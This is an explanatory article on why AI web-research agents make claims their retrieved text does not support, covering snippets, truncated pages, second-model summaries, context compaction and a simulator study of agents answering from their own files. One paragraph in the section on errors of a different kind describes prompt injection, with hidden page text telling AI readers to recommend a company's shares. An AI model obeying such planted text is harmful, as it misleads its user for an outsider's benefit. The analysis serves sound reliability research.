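# Reliability of AI agents' tool use: misread search results and conclusions the retrieved text does not support

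## How a web-research agent works, and what it means for a text to support a claim

A web-research agent is a language model that answers questions by searching the web, opening pages and reasoning over the text it retrieves. Chatbots with a search function work this way, as do deep research agents, which run many searches, often over several minutes, and write a long report with citations. Searching lets a model answer questions about events later than its training data, and citations let readers check its claims against the sources. But even when the search and page retrieval work correctly, the agent can still write a sentence that the text does not support. Many citations in deep research reports do not support the sentences beside them.

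The word "agent" has had many meanings in computing. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defined agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). The programmer Simon Willison quoted this definition on his blog as a clear one.

### The loop

The model receives the user's question and a description of the available tools. It generates text that may include a tool call, which is the name of a tool plus its inputs, such as a search query. The model cannot run the call itself. The harness, the software around the model, runs it and adds the result, called the observation, to the text the model reads next. The model then produces either another call or an answer. In the documentation for its harness, Anthropic describes a loop that ends when the model responds without a tool call or when the run reaches a limit on turns or spending. So unless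 a developer adds a check, the model's own output determines when the evidence counts as sufficient.

The context window is everything the model can read at one time: the question, the tool descriptions, its own earlier messages and every observation so far. When a long run approaches the window's size limit, Anthropic's harness replaces the older messages with a summary. The trace is the full record of messages, calls and observations, so it may contain text that the model can no longer read.

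Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used this design in *WebGPT*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 model to operate a text-only browser, with a few commands for searching Bing, clicking links, scrolling, finding phrases and quoting passages. When browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the question and the passages it had quoted. The team found that, besides repeating popular misconceptions, the model still wrote falsehoods of its own, typically by making mistakes when paraphrasing or combining information.

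Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, then showed that a model could run such a loop without special training. With three to six worked examples in the prompt, it could alternate between thoughts, actions and observations to answer questions about Wikipedia content. In ReAct, a thought is text that calls no tool and brings back no observation. It is only added to the context for the next step, where the agent's own notes appear alongside the text it retrieved. *DeepPlanner* (2025), a method for training deep research agents, also has the model work at each step from the question, all its earlier reasoning and actions, and all the tool responses so far.

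Web-research agents mainly use two tools, web search and page fetch. Web search takes a query and returns a list of results, usually with each page's title, address and a short extract called a snippet. Page fetch takes one address and returns the page as text or as a summary. The agent usually searches, picks the promising results and fetches them, but it may also skip the fetch and answer from the snippets. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* returns the full text up to a length limit that the developer can set; the company estimates about 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for an average web page and 125,000 for a research paper. OpenAI offers its models separate actions for searching, opening a page and finding text within a page, and its reasoning models can refine their searches as they read.

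The documentation for Anthropic's *Web search tool* includes a short trace. To find out when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born, the model sends the query "claude shannon birth date", receives a Wikipedia result, and answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The answer is followed by a citation with an extract from the article, cut off because the field holds at most 150 characters. The extract contains the dates of Shannon's life and the start of a list of his professions, but it does not mention Petoskey. The full article may well do so, but a reader has to open it to check the birthplace.

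The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. In such a process, the agent never has direct access to the true state of its environment. It receives partial observations and uses them to update a belief state, its working picture of the environment. At step t, the agent forms a plan from its belief state bₜ and its goal g, pₜ = Φ(bₜ, g), and then chooses an action from the belief state and the plan, aₜ = E(bₜ, pₜ). A mistake in bₜ can therefore affect the next search. It can also persist after that search, even if every later observation is accurate, because each new belief state depends on the previous one as well as on the new observation.

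### Support and truth

Suppose a user asks when a company's battery plant opened. The agent finds a page with a single sentence about it: the plant was "announced in 2019 and employs 300". The agent reports that the plant opened in 2019.

The page does not support the claim that the plant opened in 2019, because it gives no opening date and companies often announce a plant years before it starts work. The mistake is easy to make, since a plant with 300 employees has presumably opened and 2019 is the only year on the page. The claim may still be true if construction was quick.

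A text supports a claim if a careful reader could conclude the claim from that text alone. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement s is attributable to a passage P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". The statement must be understandable without any context other than its date. For example, if a page says only that a plant was scheduled to open in 2019, few hearers would affirm "according to this page, the plant opened in 2019".

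The test allows some reasoning. One of their examples is a paragraph with George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album. It supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, although the number 25 isn't in the paragraph. In a harder example, a passage lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement gives the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy's total as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the theatrical editions, which the passage specifies only for the first. Careful people can disagree about such cases, so any count of unsupported claims depends partly on who judges the claims.

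A claim can also lack support in more than one way. FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that Yao and colleagues used, has three labels for claims: supports, refutes and not enough info. The plant page refutes "the plant employs 500" and doesn't have enough information to confirm or refute "the plant opened in 2019". Both claims are unsupported, but the second is harder to catch because nothing on the page contradicts it.

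Support and truth vary independently, as the plant example shows:

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The page supports the claim** | "The plant employs 300", and it does | "The plant employs 300", but the page is old and the staff has grown to 450 |
| **The page does not support the claim** | "The plant opened in 2019", and by luck it did | "The plant opened in 2019", but it opened in 2022 |

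Checking whether a text supports a claim means comparing the two, which is faster and leaves less to argue about than investigating whether the claim is true. Nakano and colleagues gave this reason for asking paid contractors to rate each claim by its support, without requiring them to do their own research. Their standard was slightly looser than the definition above because it also accepted common knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues also avoid making absolute judgements about whether a statement is factual.

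A test that grades only final answers counts the case in the lower left cell of the table as a success. Yao and colleagues read 50 correct answers from their agent by hand and found that three of them (6 percent) rested on reasoning or facts that the model had made up. The figure was 14 percent for the same model reasoning without tools. The samples are small and the model is old, but the results show that an agent can reach a correct answer through steps that its evidence does not support.

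### Names for the errors

| Term | Definition | In the plant example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A claim that nothing the agent retrieved supports | "The plant cost $400 million", when no retrieved page mentions a cost |
| Misattribution | A claim whose citation points to a source that does not support it, though another retrieved source does | "The plant employs 300", with a link to a news story that never mentions staff |
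| Over-extraction | Taking from a snippet or summary a detail that it does not state | "The plant hired 300 people in 2019", from a snippet that reads "announced in 2019 and employs 300" |
| Propagation | A later step or claim that rests on an earlier unsupported one | "By 2026 the plant had run for seven years", from the supposed opening in 2019 |
| Abstention | Saying that the evidence does not settle the question | "The plant was announced in 2019; the page gives no opening date" |

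Abstention is not an error, and it is the right response to the user's question about the plant, given this page. The four errors overlap. If the agent saw only the snippet, "opened in 2019" is an over-extraction in how it arose and a fabrication in what resulted. If the agent had also retrieved a news story about an opening ceremony in December 2019, the same sentence with the same link would be a misattribution.

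A checker needs the trace, or at least a list of everything the agent retrieved, to tell fabrication from misattribution, because the cited page alone is not enough. OpenAI gives developers such a list separately from the citations, and notes that the list is often longer. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) accordingly defines fabrication against all the evidence in the recorded run. Its definition of misattribution is slightly wider than the one in the table, because it covers a bad citation whether or not another retrieved source supports the claim.

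When an error propagates, evaluators have to find the step that introduced it. The subtraction behind "seven years" is correct, but an earlier step mistook the plant's announcement for its opening. Annotators for *AgentHallu* (2026), a collection of 693 agent traces, checked whether each suspect step introduced an error or passed on an earlier one. If it passed one on, they traced the error back to its source. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of agents in industrial workflows, makes a related distinction between a broken evidence chain and a broken inference chain. The plant agent broke the evidence chain; it would have broken the inference chain if it had read the year correctly and then miscounted.

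These labels often don't fit whole sentences. For example, the page supports only half of "the plant, which opened in 2019, employs 300". Evaluators therefore split sentences into atomic claims, which can each be checked as a single fact. Each claim has to make sense by itself, so evaluators first replace the "it" in "it employs 300" with what it refers to. The sentence about Shannon splits into a birth date, which the printed extract supports, and a birthplace, which it does not.

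A long report contains more atomic claims than people can readily check by hand, so many evaluations use an LLM judge, a language model that receives a claim and a text and returns a verdict on whether the text supports the claim. An LLM judge can misread a text just as an agent can. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM judge to evaluate agents' actions, with separate instructions for each kind of risky situation.

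### Two errors of a different kind

An agent can read a page correctly and still repeat something false because the page is false. Nakano and colleagues asked their model whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, and it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. This was one of the cases in which the model relied on unreliable sources. It needed a better source, or a second one that disagreed, rather than a closer reading. Such cases belong in the upper right cell of the table, and Rashkin and colleagues leave them to separate measures of source quality.

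An agent can also follow instructions that someone has hidden in a page, an attack called prompt injection. The plant page might contain invisible text telling any AI system that reads it to recommend the company's shares. An agent that complies has treated part of an observation as an order from its user, which is a different error from misreading the page. Zhang and colleagues group hidden prompt injections with adversarial manipulation, and draw their own tests from situations that arise without an attacker. The two errors also need different defences. Anthropic lets its fetch tool open only addresses that came from the user or from earlier tool results, because an address the model composed could send private data to a stranger's server. That restriction does not prevent an agent from reading the announcement of a plant as evidence that it has opened.

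### From the page to the report

A fact passes through five stages on its way into a report: page, observation, reading, inference and report. The page is the text as the publisher put it online. In a longer version of the plant page, that text might include the line "production began in March 2022" near the bottom. The observation is whatever part of the page the tool returns, and a snippet or shortened page may stop before that line. The reading is the model's interpretation of the observation. Even with the 2022 line in view, the model can mistake the announcement for an opening. In the inference stage, the model combines its readings with each other and with what it learned in training, and arrives at the seven years of operation or a ranking of the plant against a rival's. In the report, the model states the result and attaches a link, which may go to a different page from the one that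 contained the fact. Errors at different stages need different corrections. Fetching the whole page restores a missing line, but it does not fix a misreading or a wrong link.

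## What snippets, truncated pages and summaries leave out

An agent rarely reads a web page as published. A search engine picks out an extract, or a fetch tool converts the page to text and may cut it short. Some tools have a second model summarise the page, and in long runs the harness compresses old observations to save space. Any of these steps can drop the words that limit a statement, and the agent then proceeds without them or guesses what they were.

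Suppose a trade magazine has published an article about the battery plant. The table follows one passage from the article into an agent's report.

| Where the text appears | Wording | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Article | "According to the company, a pilot line at the plant cut the energy used per battery cell by up to 30 percent in 2023. Auditors found no such gain on the main line." | |
| Snippet | "… a pilot line at the plant cut the energy used per battery cell by up to 30 percent in 2023. Auditors found …" | The source of the figure and the auditors' finding are gone |
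| Summary of the agent's earlier searches | "Auditors found that the plant cut energy use per cell by 30 percent in 2023." | "Pilot line" and "up to" are gone, and the auditors have become the source |
| Report | "The plant makes its cells with 30 percent less energy." | The year is gone, and a past result has become a present fact |

The agent never opened the article. When the harness prompted the model to summarise its searches, the model over-extracted by completing the cut-off sentence about the auditors with a guess. When it later wrote the report, it could read only that summary. Nothing in the summary hinted at a pilot line or a disagreement, so the model had no reason to look for the audit.

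### What a search returns

Each result from Anthropic's search tool includes the date of the site's last update. An article from 2019 may carry a date from 2025 if the publisher has changed the site since then. An agent that finds no date in the snippet may mistake the update date for the article's publication date. At least one open-source client copies the update date into a field named for the publication date.

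Developers receive the content of Anthropic's search results only in encrypted form, which they send back so the model can read it again later. A developer checking the agent's work therefore sees the short extracts attached to citations, but not the full text the model received.

OpenAI lets developers set the amount of search-result text the model receives to low, medium or high, and recommends low for looking up a few details. A separate cap limits how much text the searches in one run can return, and OpenAI warns that research across many pages may stop at this cap unless the developer lifts it. The search context window is also limited to 128,000 tokens, even for models that can otherwise read more. So how much of a page the model sees depends partly on cost settings that the user probably doesn't know about.

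Snippets can leave out a claim's qualifications because search engines tend to choose text that matches the query, and qualifications often use different words from the claim. A search for "battery plant energy 30 percent" matches the company's claim much better than it matches the auditors' reply. Snippets can also leave out names and dates, which often appear only in the headline or first paragraph, while later sentences say "the company" or "last year". If an agent working in 2026 reads "last year" in a snippet from a 2021 article, it may report the year as 2025 instead of 2020.

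There is little published evidence on how often agents cite pages they have seen only as snippets. Developers could estimate this from their own records. For example, OpenAI's tool logs searches and page openings separately, so a developer can count the cited pages that the agent never opened. The count would be only a rough guide, because a search result may contain much more of the page than a snippet of two or three lines.

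### Converting and cutting the page

Fetching a page can give an agent more text than a snippet does, but some of the page may still be lost. The tool has to extract the text from a file of code that also contains menus, scripts and layout instructions. Anthropic's fetch tool doesn't support pages that depend on JavaScript, the code that many sites use to load their content. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* describes a test in which a long programming tutorial came back as a title, a preview notice and the placeholder for a menu. Claude recognised in this case that the tutorial was missing. An agent that doesn't notice could write a plausible summary from the title and what it learned in training.

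Conversion can also separate the cells of a table from their headers. If "Employees 300 450" arrives without the header row that gives the years 2022 and 2024, the agent has to guess which figure is current. If the note "in thousands" is lost, the agent's answer will be too small by a factor of a thousand. Anthropic's tool also stores copies of pages, so it may return an older version than the one online.

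The tool then cuts the text if it exceeds the developer's limit, and what survives depends on its position in the file. Agent Ecosystem Testing found that menus and other standard material before the first heading made up 81 percent of the text returned from a short documentation page and 97.5 percent from a longer one. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the text returned from one tutorial page ended in the middle of a web address, before the tutorial began. When the site offered the short page in Markdown, a plain text format, that page's share of standard material before the first heading fell to 5 percent. The tester examined only a few pages, so these percentages don't describe the web in general, but they show that a seemingly generous limit can leave little room for the article. On pages with less clutter, the cut is more likely to remove footnotes, corrections and sections on limitations,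 which tend to come last.

Newer versions of Anthropic's tools let the model write code that filters a page or a list of results before any of it enters the context window. According to Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering*, this is the default when its Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models use the new tools. The company says filtering reduces token use while maintaining answer quality. It can remove menus that would otherwise use up the limit. However, the model has to decide what is relevant before it has read the text. A filter that kept only lines with the word "opened" would discard the plant page's line "production began in March 2022", which answers the user's question.

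Filtering also makes the trace harder to interpret. By default, the trace includes the unfiltered search results, although the model read only the filter's output. A checker who assumes the model read everything in the trace could conclude that it misread a line the filter had removed. Developers can exclude the raw results from the trace, but then it doesn't show what the filter removed.

### Summaries by a second model

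Some fetch tools don't show the agent the page. They pass it to a second model, often smaller and cheaper, with a question from the agent, and return that model's answer. If the question is when a plant opened, the second model may answer "2019", the year the plant was announced. The agent then receives the wrong date as a tool result, without the original wording that might have let it catch the error.

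Research on these tools is thin, and most of the relevant evidence comes from studies in which models summarise whole documents. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models summarised 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. The researchers looked for three changes that broaden a result:

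- The summary drops the limits on who or what the result applies to, as in "parental warmth is protective", which doesn't specify how many people or which ones.
- A result in the past tense, which describes the people in the study, moves into the present tense.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

A conclusion in the original or the summary counted as generalised if it had at least one of these features. The most recent models summarised 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a generalised conclusion. The table gives the number of their summaries with a generalised conclusion.

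| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The study's best-known result, which comes from subtracting the 20 original conclusions, is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases. These three models overgeneralised more when asked to be accurate. The researchers suggest that telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies might make inaccuracies more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can make them think of it, but they didn't test this explanation. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76 percent.

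Peters and Chin-Yee report no significant difference in generalised conclusions between the Claude models' summaries and the original abstracts. This is weak evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't overgeneralise, because its summaries had twice as many generalised conclusions as the abstracts, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064).

Medical experts had already summarised the same 100 articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors, and their conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The odds that a model's summary of a full article contained a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times those for an expert's summary (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

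The changes in these counts vary widely in seriousness. In one example, surgery that "was associated" with fewer cancers became surgery that "is associated" with fewer cancers, which few readers would call an error. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that what counts as a mistake depends on what a summary is for. Peters and Chin-Yee themselves say that some broad statements are justified, and they didn't check whether the evidence in each study warranted the broader wording. Given a plain request, the four older models added a recommendation missing from the original in only 1.5 to 3 percent of summaries.

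Other changes would mislead a research agent badly. According to one abstract, the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 summarised this as "an effective and safe treatment option". The summary left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim of safety that wasn't in the abstract's conclusion. In another abstract, each additional favourable factor "was associated" with a lower risk of diabetes. In ChatGPT-4o's summary, every healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". The study classifies this as a change of tense, but the summary also turned a correlation into a cause. An agent that received only the summary could not recover the original meaning.

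Overstatement can also begin when a model reads the source. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and two leading language models interpret general statements that give no quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective". Its results suggest that the models may interpret such statements more broadly than their authors intended. If so, a claim may become broader each time an agent summarizes an earlier summary.

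Peters and Chin-Yee collected their last summaries in March 2025, and models have changed a great deal since. Later results are better, though they come from a different task. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models answered set questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented or distorted nothing in 75 answers each, although that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 4 percent. Of two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash made two such errors and GPT-5 Nano made seven. GPT-5 Nano misread descriptions of methods, which affected its judgement of how strong the evidence was. These errors are a reason for caution about fetch tools that use a small model to read pages.

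The larger models in that study omitted more than the smaller ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted the most. A summary with no false sentences can still mislead an agent if it leaves out the condition under which a result holds. Common ways of evaluating summaries may miss such omissions. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) argues that when people judge summaries by choosing the one they prefer, they may reward fluent writing even if it leaves out too much of the source.

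Shortened text also often loses expressions of doubt, especially when the source is speech. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined shortened transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos about health. Compression tended to remove conversational hedges, the informal phrases speakers use to weaken a claim, though the effect varied with how the researchers set up the input. More formal expressions of uncertainty survived better. A summary of an interview or forum post may therefore sound more certain than a summary of a scientific paper, because the speaker or writer expressed doubt informally.

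### Compressing old observations

An agent can also lose an observation after reading it, when the harness shortens the history of a long run, a process called compaction. According to *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), compaction usually starts when the history reaches a developer-chosen fraction of the model's token limit. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts that fraction at 0.90 to 0.95 in most harnesses, so with a limit of 200,000 tokens, compaction would start at 180,000 to 190,000. The model can't use anything discarded by compaction after that point (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026).

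The simplest method is to clear old tool results. Salle and colleagues ran a version of this in OpenCode, an open-source harness. The agent keeps its latest turn and about 40,000 tokens of recent tool results. The harness replaces older results with a short notice that they were cleared, but keeps the name and inputs of each call. The agent can see that it fetched the plant page, but not what the page contained. If it misread the page and wrote "the plant opened in 2019", that sentence stays in its context after the text that contradicts it has been removed. Clearing can still be worthwhile, because old results also distract the model. According to Salle and colleagues, Anthropic has reported a 29 percent improvement on an internal test of search agents from clearing alone.

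More often, harnesses have a model summarise the run so far and continue from the summary. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) collects 29 prompts that agent systems use for this, 21 of which call for decisions or next steps as well as a record of events. The summary therefore mixes what the tools returned with what the model concluded or planned, and the agent can't tell them apart afterwards.

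Min and Chen then examined 26,881 entries in summaries from the open-source harness OpenClaw, whose agent was working with simulated apps such as messaging. They used an automated judge to check whether each entry had a source in a tool result or the previous summary. By this measure, 17.9 percent had no source. The share was 3.4 percent for exact identifiers, 21 percent for decisions and 67.7 percent for open to-dos.

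The high figure for to-dos is not an error rate, because a plan naturally has no source in a tool result. The judge didn't count the user's instructions as a source either, so an accurate restatement of the task could count as unsupported. The judge was also strict, and Min and Chen treat their figures as upper bounds. But an invented entry counts as supported once a later summary copies it, because the earlier summary is then its source. For web research, the 3.4 percent figure is probably more relevant, since facts such as names and dates resemble identifiers more than plans.

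Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the agent was acting on a specific entry in the summary. Of these entries, 22 were not supported by any tool result, and three contradicted a tool result. In one case, a user had asked the agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to sending the list of films, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. Such a trace doesn't prove that the run would have succeeded with a better summary. A separate comparison gives a better idea of how summaries affect performance. The same model solved 84.1 percent of a set of tasks with its full history, 76.8 percent with OpenClaw's summaries, and 53.2 percent with only the most recent part of the history.

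Salle and colleagues found less damage on long programming and research tasks. For two models with context windows of a million tokens, scores barely changed when compaction happened earlier and more often. They attribute this to the files the agent keeps on disk and can reread. The task's rules had no such backup. In one test, the user's message contained three rules against cheating, and on average about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Similarly, a web-research agent can fetch a page again if the summary keeps the address, but it can't recover the user's instruction to use only figures from after 2022 if the summary omits it.

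The choice of model for the summary matters too. On one of the benchmarks, methods that discarded more, such as having a smaller model write the summary, lowered some agents' scores by up to 20 points and made no difference to others. Small models can also benefit from compaction. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), a model with 1.2 billion parameters correctly answered 33.5 percent of questions about earlier sessions when given a compacted history, 24.7 percent when the harness cut the history short, and 17.6 percent when given the full history of 32,000 tokens.

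None of these experiments measured how often compaction changes a fact from a web page that later appears in a report. Some harnesses are moving away from relying on a single summary. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's coding agent Codex can keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows, including old tool results missing from the notes. The company acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details.

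## Misreading a result that contains the answer

An agent can answer wrongly even when the page it retrieved supports the right answer. Suppose the article about the battery plant includes a table with 300 employees in 2022 and 450 in 2024, and the user asks how many people work there now. The agent might take the figure from the 2022 column, or from a table about the company's other plant. It might also ignore the table because it remembers a different number from training. If the user asks about annual output instead, the agent might copy the figure but get the unit wrong.

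Misreadings are hard to count on the live web because a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the agent missed the right page or misread it. Annotators have to read the agent's trace to find out, as they did for AgentHallu. Researchers have made the two easier to tell apart by using fixed collections of labelled documents and tools whose output they can reproduce exactly.

### One simulation, two files

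PHREEQC is a program that simulates the chemistry of water and the minerals and gases it touches. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, gave agents access to it and asked them 158 multiple-choice questions about its results, such as the pH of a solution after a certain step. The team had started with 200 questions, re-run the simulation for each, and dropped 42 that had a defective answer key, unclear wording or an unstable result. The wrong options for numeric questions typically differ from the right one in the last digit, so an agent has to run the simulation and read the value. Without the simulator, no model got more than 46.2 percent right.

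PHREEQC writes its results to a report, and the longest report was about 847,000 characters. The team compared two main ways of giving the report to the agent. In the inline condition, the harness pasted the report into the agent's context, cutting out the middle if it exceeded 100,000 characters. In the table-of-contents condition, the harness kept the report in a file and gave the agent a list of its sections with line numbers, so the agent could choose which parts to open. Many harnesses now save long tool results to files to reduce token use.

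An agent can also ask PHREEQC to write chosen quantities to a second file. Both files contain the same result, but the second shows more digits, while the report shows each value with the same number of digits as the answer options. One question asked for the pH of pure water after the first addition of sulphuric acid. The options were 2.750, 2.751, 2.748 and 2.745. GPT-5.1, working from a table of contents, went through these steps:

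| Step | Action and result |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent writes the input for the simulation and requests a second file with the pH. |
| 2 | It runs the simulation. The harness returns the table of contents, which includes the line where the description of the solution starts. |
| 3 | It opens its own second file and finds a pH of 2.75065. |
| 4 | It answers 2.750. |

The right option was 2.751, the value in the report that the agent never opened. The agent got 2.750 by cutting off the last two digits of 2.75065 instead of rounding. One agent wrote that 2.75065 "rounds to 2.750".

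Zhang and colleagues call this behaviour evidence substitution. The agent leaves the tool's main report unopened and answers from a file it defined itself. With a table of contents, GPT-5.2 received no part of the report in 60 percent of its runs, GPT-5.1 in 53 percent, GPT-5.4 in 42 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 10 percent.

With the longer numbers, rounding sometimes led to the right option while cutting off digits led to a wrong one. GPT-5.2 chose the wrong option in 26 of 35 such cases, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27, GPT-5.4 in 15 of 31, and Sonnet in 1 of 35. The GPT models made this mistake more often when the wrong option matched the first digits of the printed number exactly (72 percent) than when the two were in different notations (39 percent), so they may have been matching strings of digits rather than comparing quantities.

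Agents also sometimes answered from a related quantity in their own files, such as the logarithm of a substance's activity, instead of the one the question asked for. When another question asked which mineral had dissolved the most, an agent saw 23.333 moles of talc and chose talc, but that was the amount present at the end. The same simulation's report listed the change in amount in a separate column.

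### Computed, seen and answered

PHREEQC gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. The team could therefore re-run all 11,007 simulator calls in 5,773 traces and search the outputs for the correct value. They also searched everything the agent had received. For each trace on a numeric question they asked:

- Did the agent compute the correct value, meaning that one of its simulations printed it? The share of runs that did is p.
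- If so, did the agent see the value in a tool result? This share is s.
- If the agent saw the value, did it answer with it? This share is c.

The product p·s·c is the share of runs in which the agent computed the value, saw it and gave it as the answer. An agent can also be right without having seen the value, by guessing or by picking the option nearest to a wrong result. If u is the share of such runs, then

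accuracy = p·s·c + u.

For GPT-5.2 the rates were as follows.

| Delivery of the report | Computed (p) | Seen (s) | Answered (c) | p·s·c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline | 0.650 | 0.966 | 0.953 | 0.60 |
| Table of contents | 0.625 | 0.907 | 0.824 | 0.47 |

These rates cover the 137 numeric questions. Over all 158 questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy was 67.7 percent inline and 58.0 percent with a table of contents. These figures are higher than the products because they include the answers in u and the 21 questions that ask for a name, a count or a comparison.

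GPT-5.2 computed the right value almost equally often in both conditions, and most of the drop in its accuracy came after that. Its accuracy on the numeric questions fell by 11.4 points. The team attributes 7.7 of those points to the last step, where the model has already seen the value and must answer with it, and 2.5 to the step before. The method can mistake a coincidental match for the correct value, for example when the same number appears for a different reaction step. The team read 58 of these traces by hand and agreed with the automatic label in 52.

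The two conditions still involved different simulations, because the agents wrote new inputs in each run. To hold the simulation fixed, the team took GPT-5.2's inline runs on 131 numeric questions and stopped each one at its first successful simulation. They then continued each run three times with the report inline and three times with a table of contents. The agent could read files but could not run the simulator again. It got 280 of 393 answers right with the report inline (71.2 percent) and 243 with a table of contents (61.8 percent), a difference of 9.4 points (95 percent confidence interval 4.6 to 14.5). The difference was about as large for reports short enough to paste in full, so truncation of the inline reports doesn't explain it.

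### Naming the right file

The team gave the agents the rounding rule and told them not to cut off digits, which should have solved the problem if rounding was the cause. In a different instruction, the team told them to treat the simulator's report as authoritative and copy the value from it exactly, and warned that the other files might match a neighbouring option.

| Model | Instruction | Runs that skipped the report | Trap cases with the wrong option | Correct after seeing the value (c) | Accuracy |
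|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 57.0% | 11 of 15 | 83.5% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Round correctly | 55.1% | 17 of 25 | 81.5% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Use the report | 0.0% | No trap cases | 98.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | None | 48.7% | 3 of 5 | 89.3% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | Round correctly | 45.9% | 14 of 19 | 81.8% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | Use the report | 1.6% | No trap cases | 99.2% | 61.7% |

With the rounding instruction, the agents had the same file and the same conversion to make, and they still got it wrong in about seven of ten trap cases. With the other instruction, they were directed to a value that already had the right number of digits, so they had nothing to convert.

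The effect on accuracy is less certain than the effect on reading. GPT-5.2 gained only 3.5 points over a single comparison run, and that run had scored better than the model's earlier runs with a table of contents. GPT-5.1 gained about eight points but stayed about five points below its inline accuracy. The team tried only one wording of each instruction, so the warning about neighbouring options may have caused part of the effect. Pasting in every report that fitted within the limit, with no added instruction, had a similar effect and doesn't require a developer to know which file is authoritative.

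But models sometimes answered incorrectly even with the right value in context. In 12 runs, GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 received both the report's version of the value and a longer number that was tempting to truncate, and they answered correctly in only three. Sonnet answered correctly in 32 of 33 such runs.

Three models showed no detectable loss of accuracy with a table of contents. Over all runs, accuracy changed by −0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, −0.5 for Sonnet and +0.2 for GPT-5.4. It fell by 11.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 for GPT-5.2, although the GPT-5.2 result was not statistically significant after correction for testing five models. Sonnet often read its own files too, in 63 percent of runs, but it usually opened the report as well and almost always rounded correctly. GPT-5.4 made the same mistakes as the weaker GPT models, but its simulations happened to produce the right value more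 often with a table of contents, which offset those mistakes. When GPT-5.4 was told to use the report, its accuracy rose from 73.4 to 81.6 percent, so it had a fault that lowered its accuracy by about eight points, even though the table of contents left its overall accuracy almost unchanged.

For comparison, a person with eight years' experience of PHREEQC attempted 75 of the questions. They answered 60 correctly and two incorrectly, and declined to choose on the other 13 because the simulation matched none of the options or the question lacked information. The person's difficulties were in setting up the simulation, whereas the GPT models also got questions wrong after computing the right answer.

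The experiment used a simulator, PHREEQC, rather than the web, and an answer could be marked wrong for a last-digit error that few readers of a research report would notice. When the team removed the answer options and accepted any value within a small tolerance, GPT-5.4 still skipped the report on 97 of 145 questions, but its accuracy on those was not much lower than on the rest. Its habit of answering from its own file therefore doesn't depend on the options, though much of the resulting loss of accuracy may. A web agent faces a similar choice when the same fact appears in a page and in its own notes, but the experiment doesn't measure how often a web agent chooses badly.

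### Finding a document and using it

Repeating a search on the live web may return different pages. BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions designed to require persistent browsing, comes with answers but no list of the pages that support them. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides a fixed collection of 100,195 documents for 830 of these questions. Fourteen students spent over 400 hours checking which documents supported each part of a question. They also marked the gold documents, which contain the final answer, sometimes only implicitly. For example, an author's list of publications can be a gold document for a question about how many papers the author wrote, even if it doesn't state the number. The collection also includes many misleading documents on related subjects.

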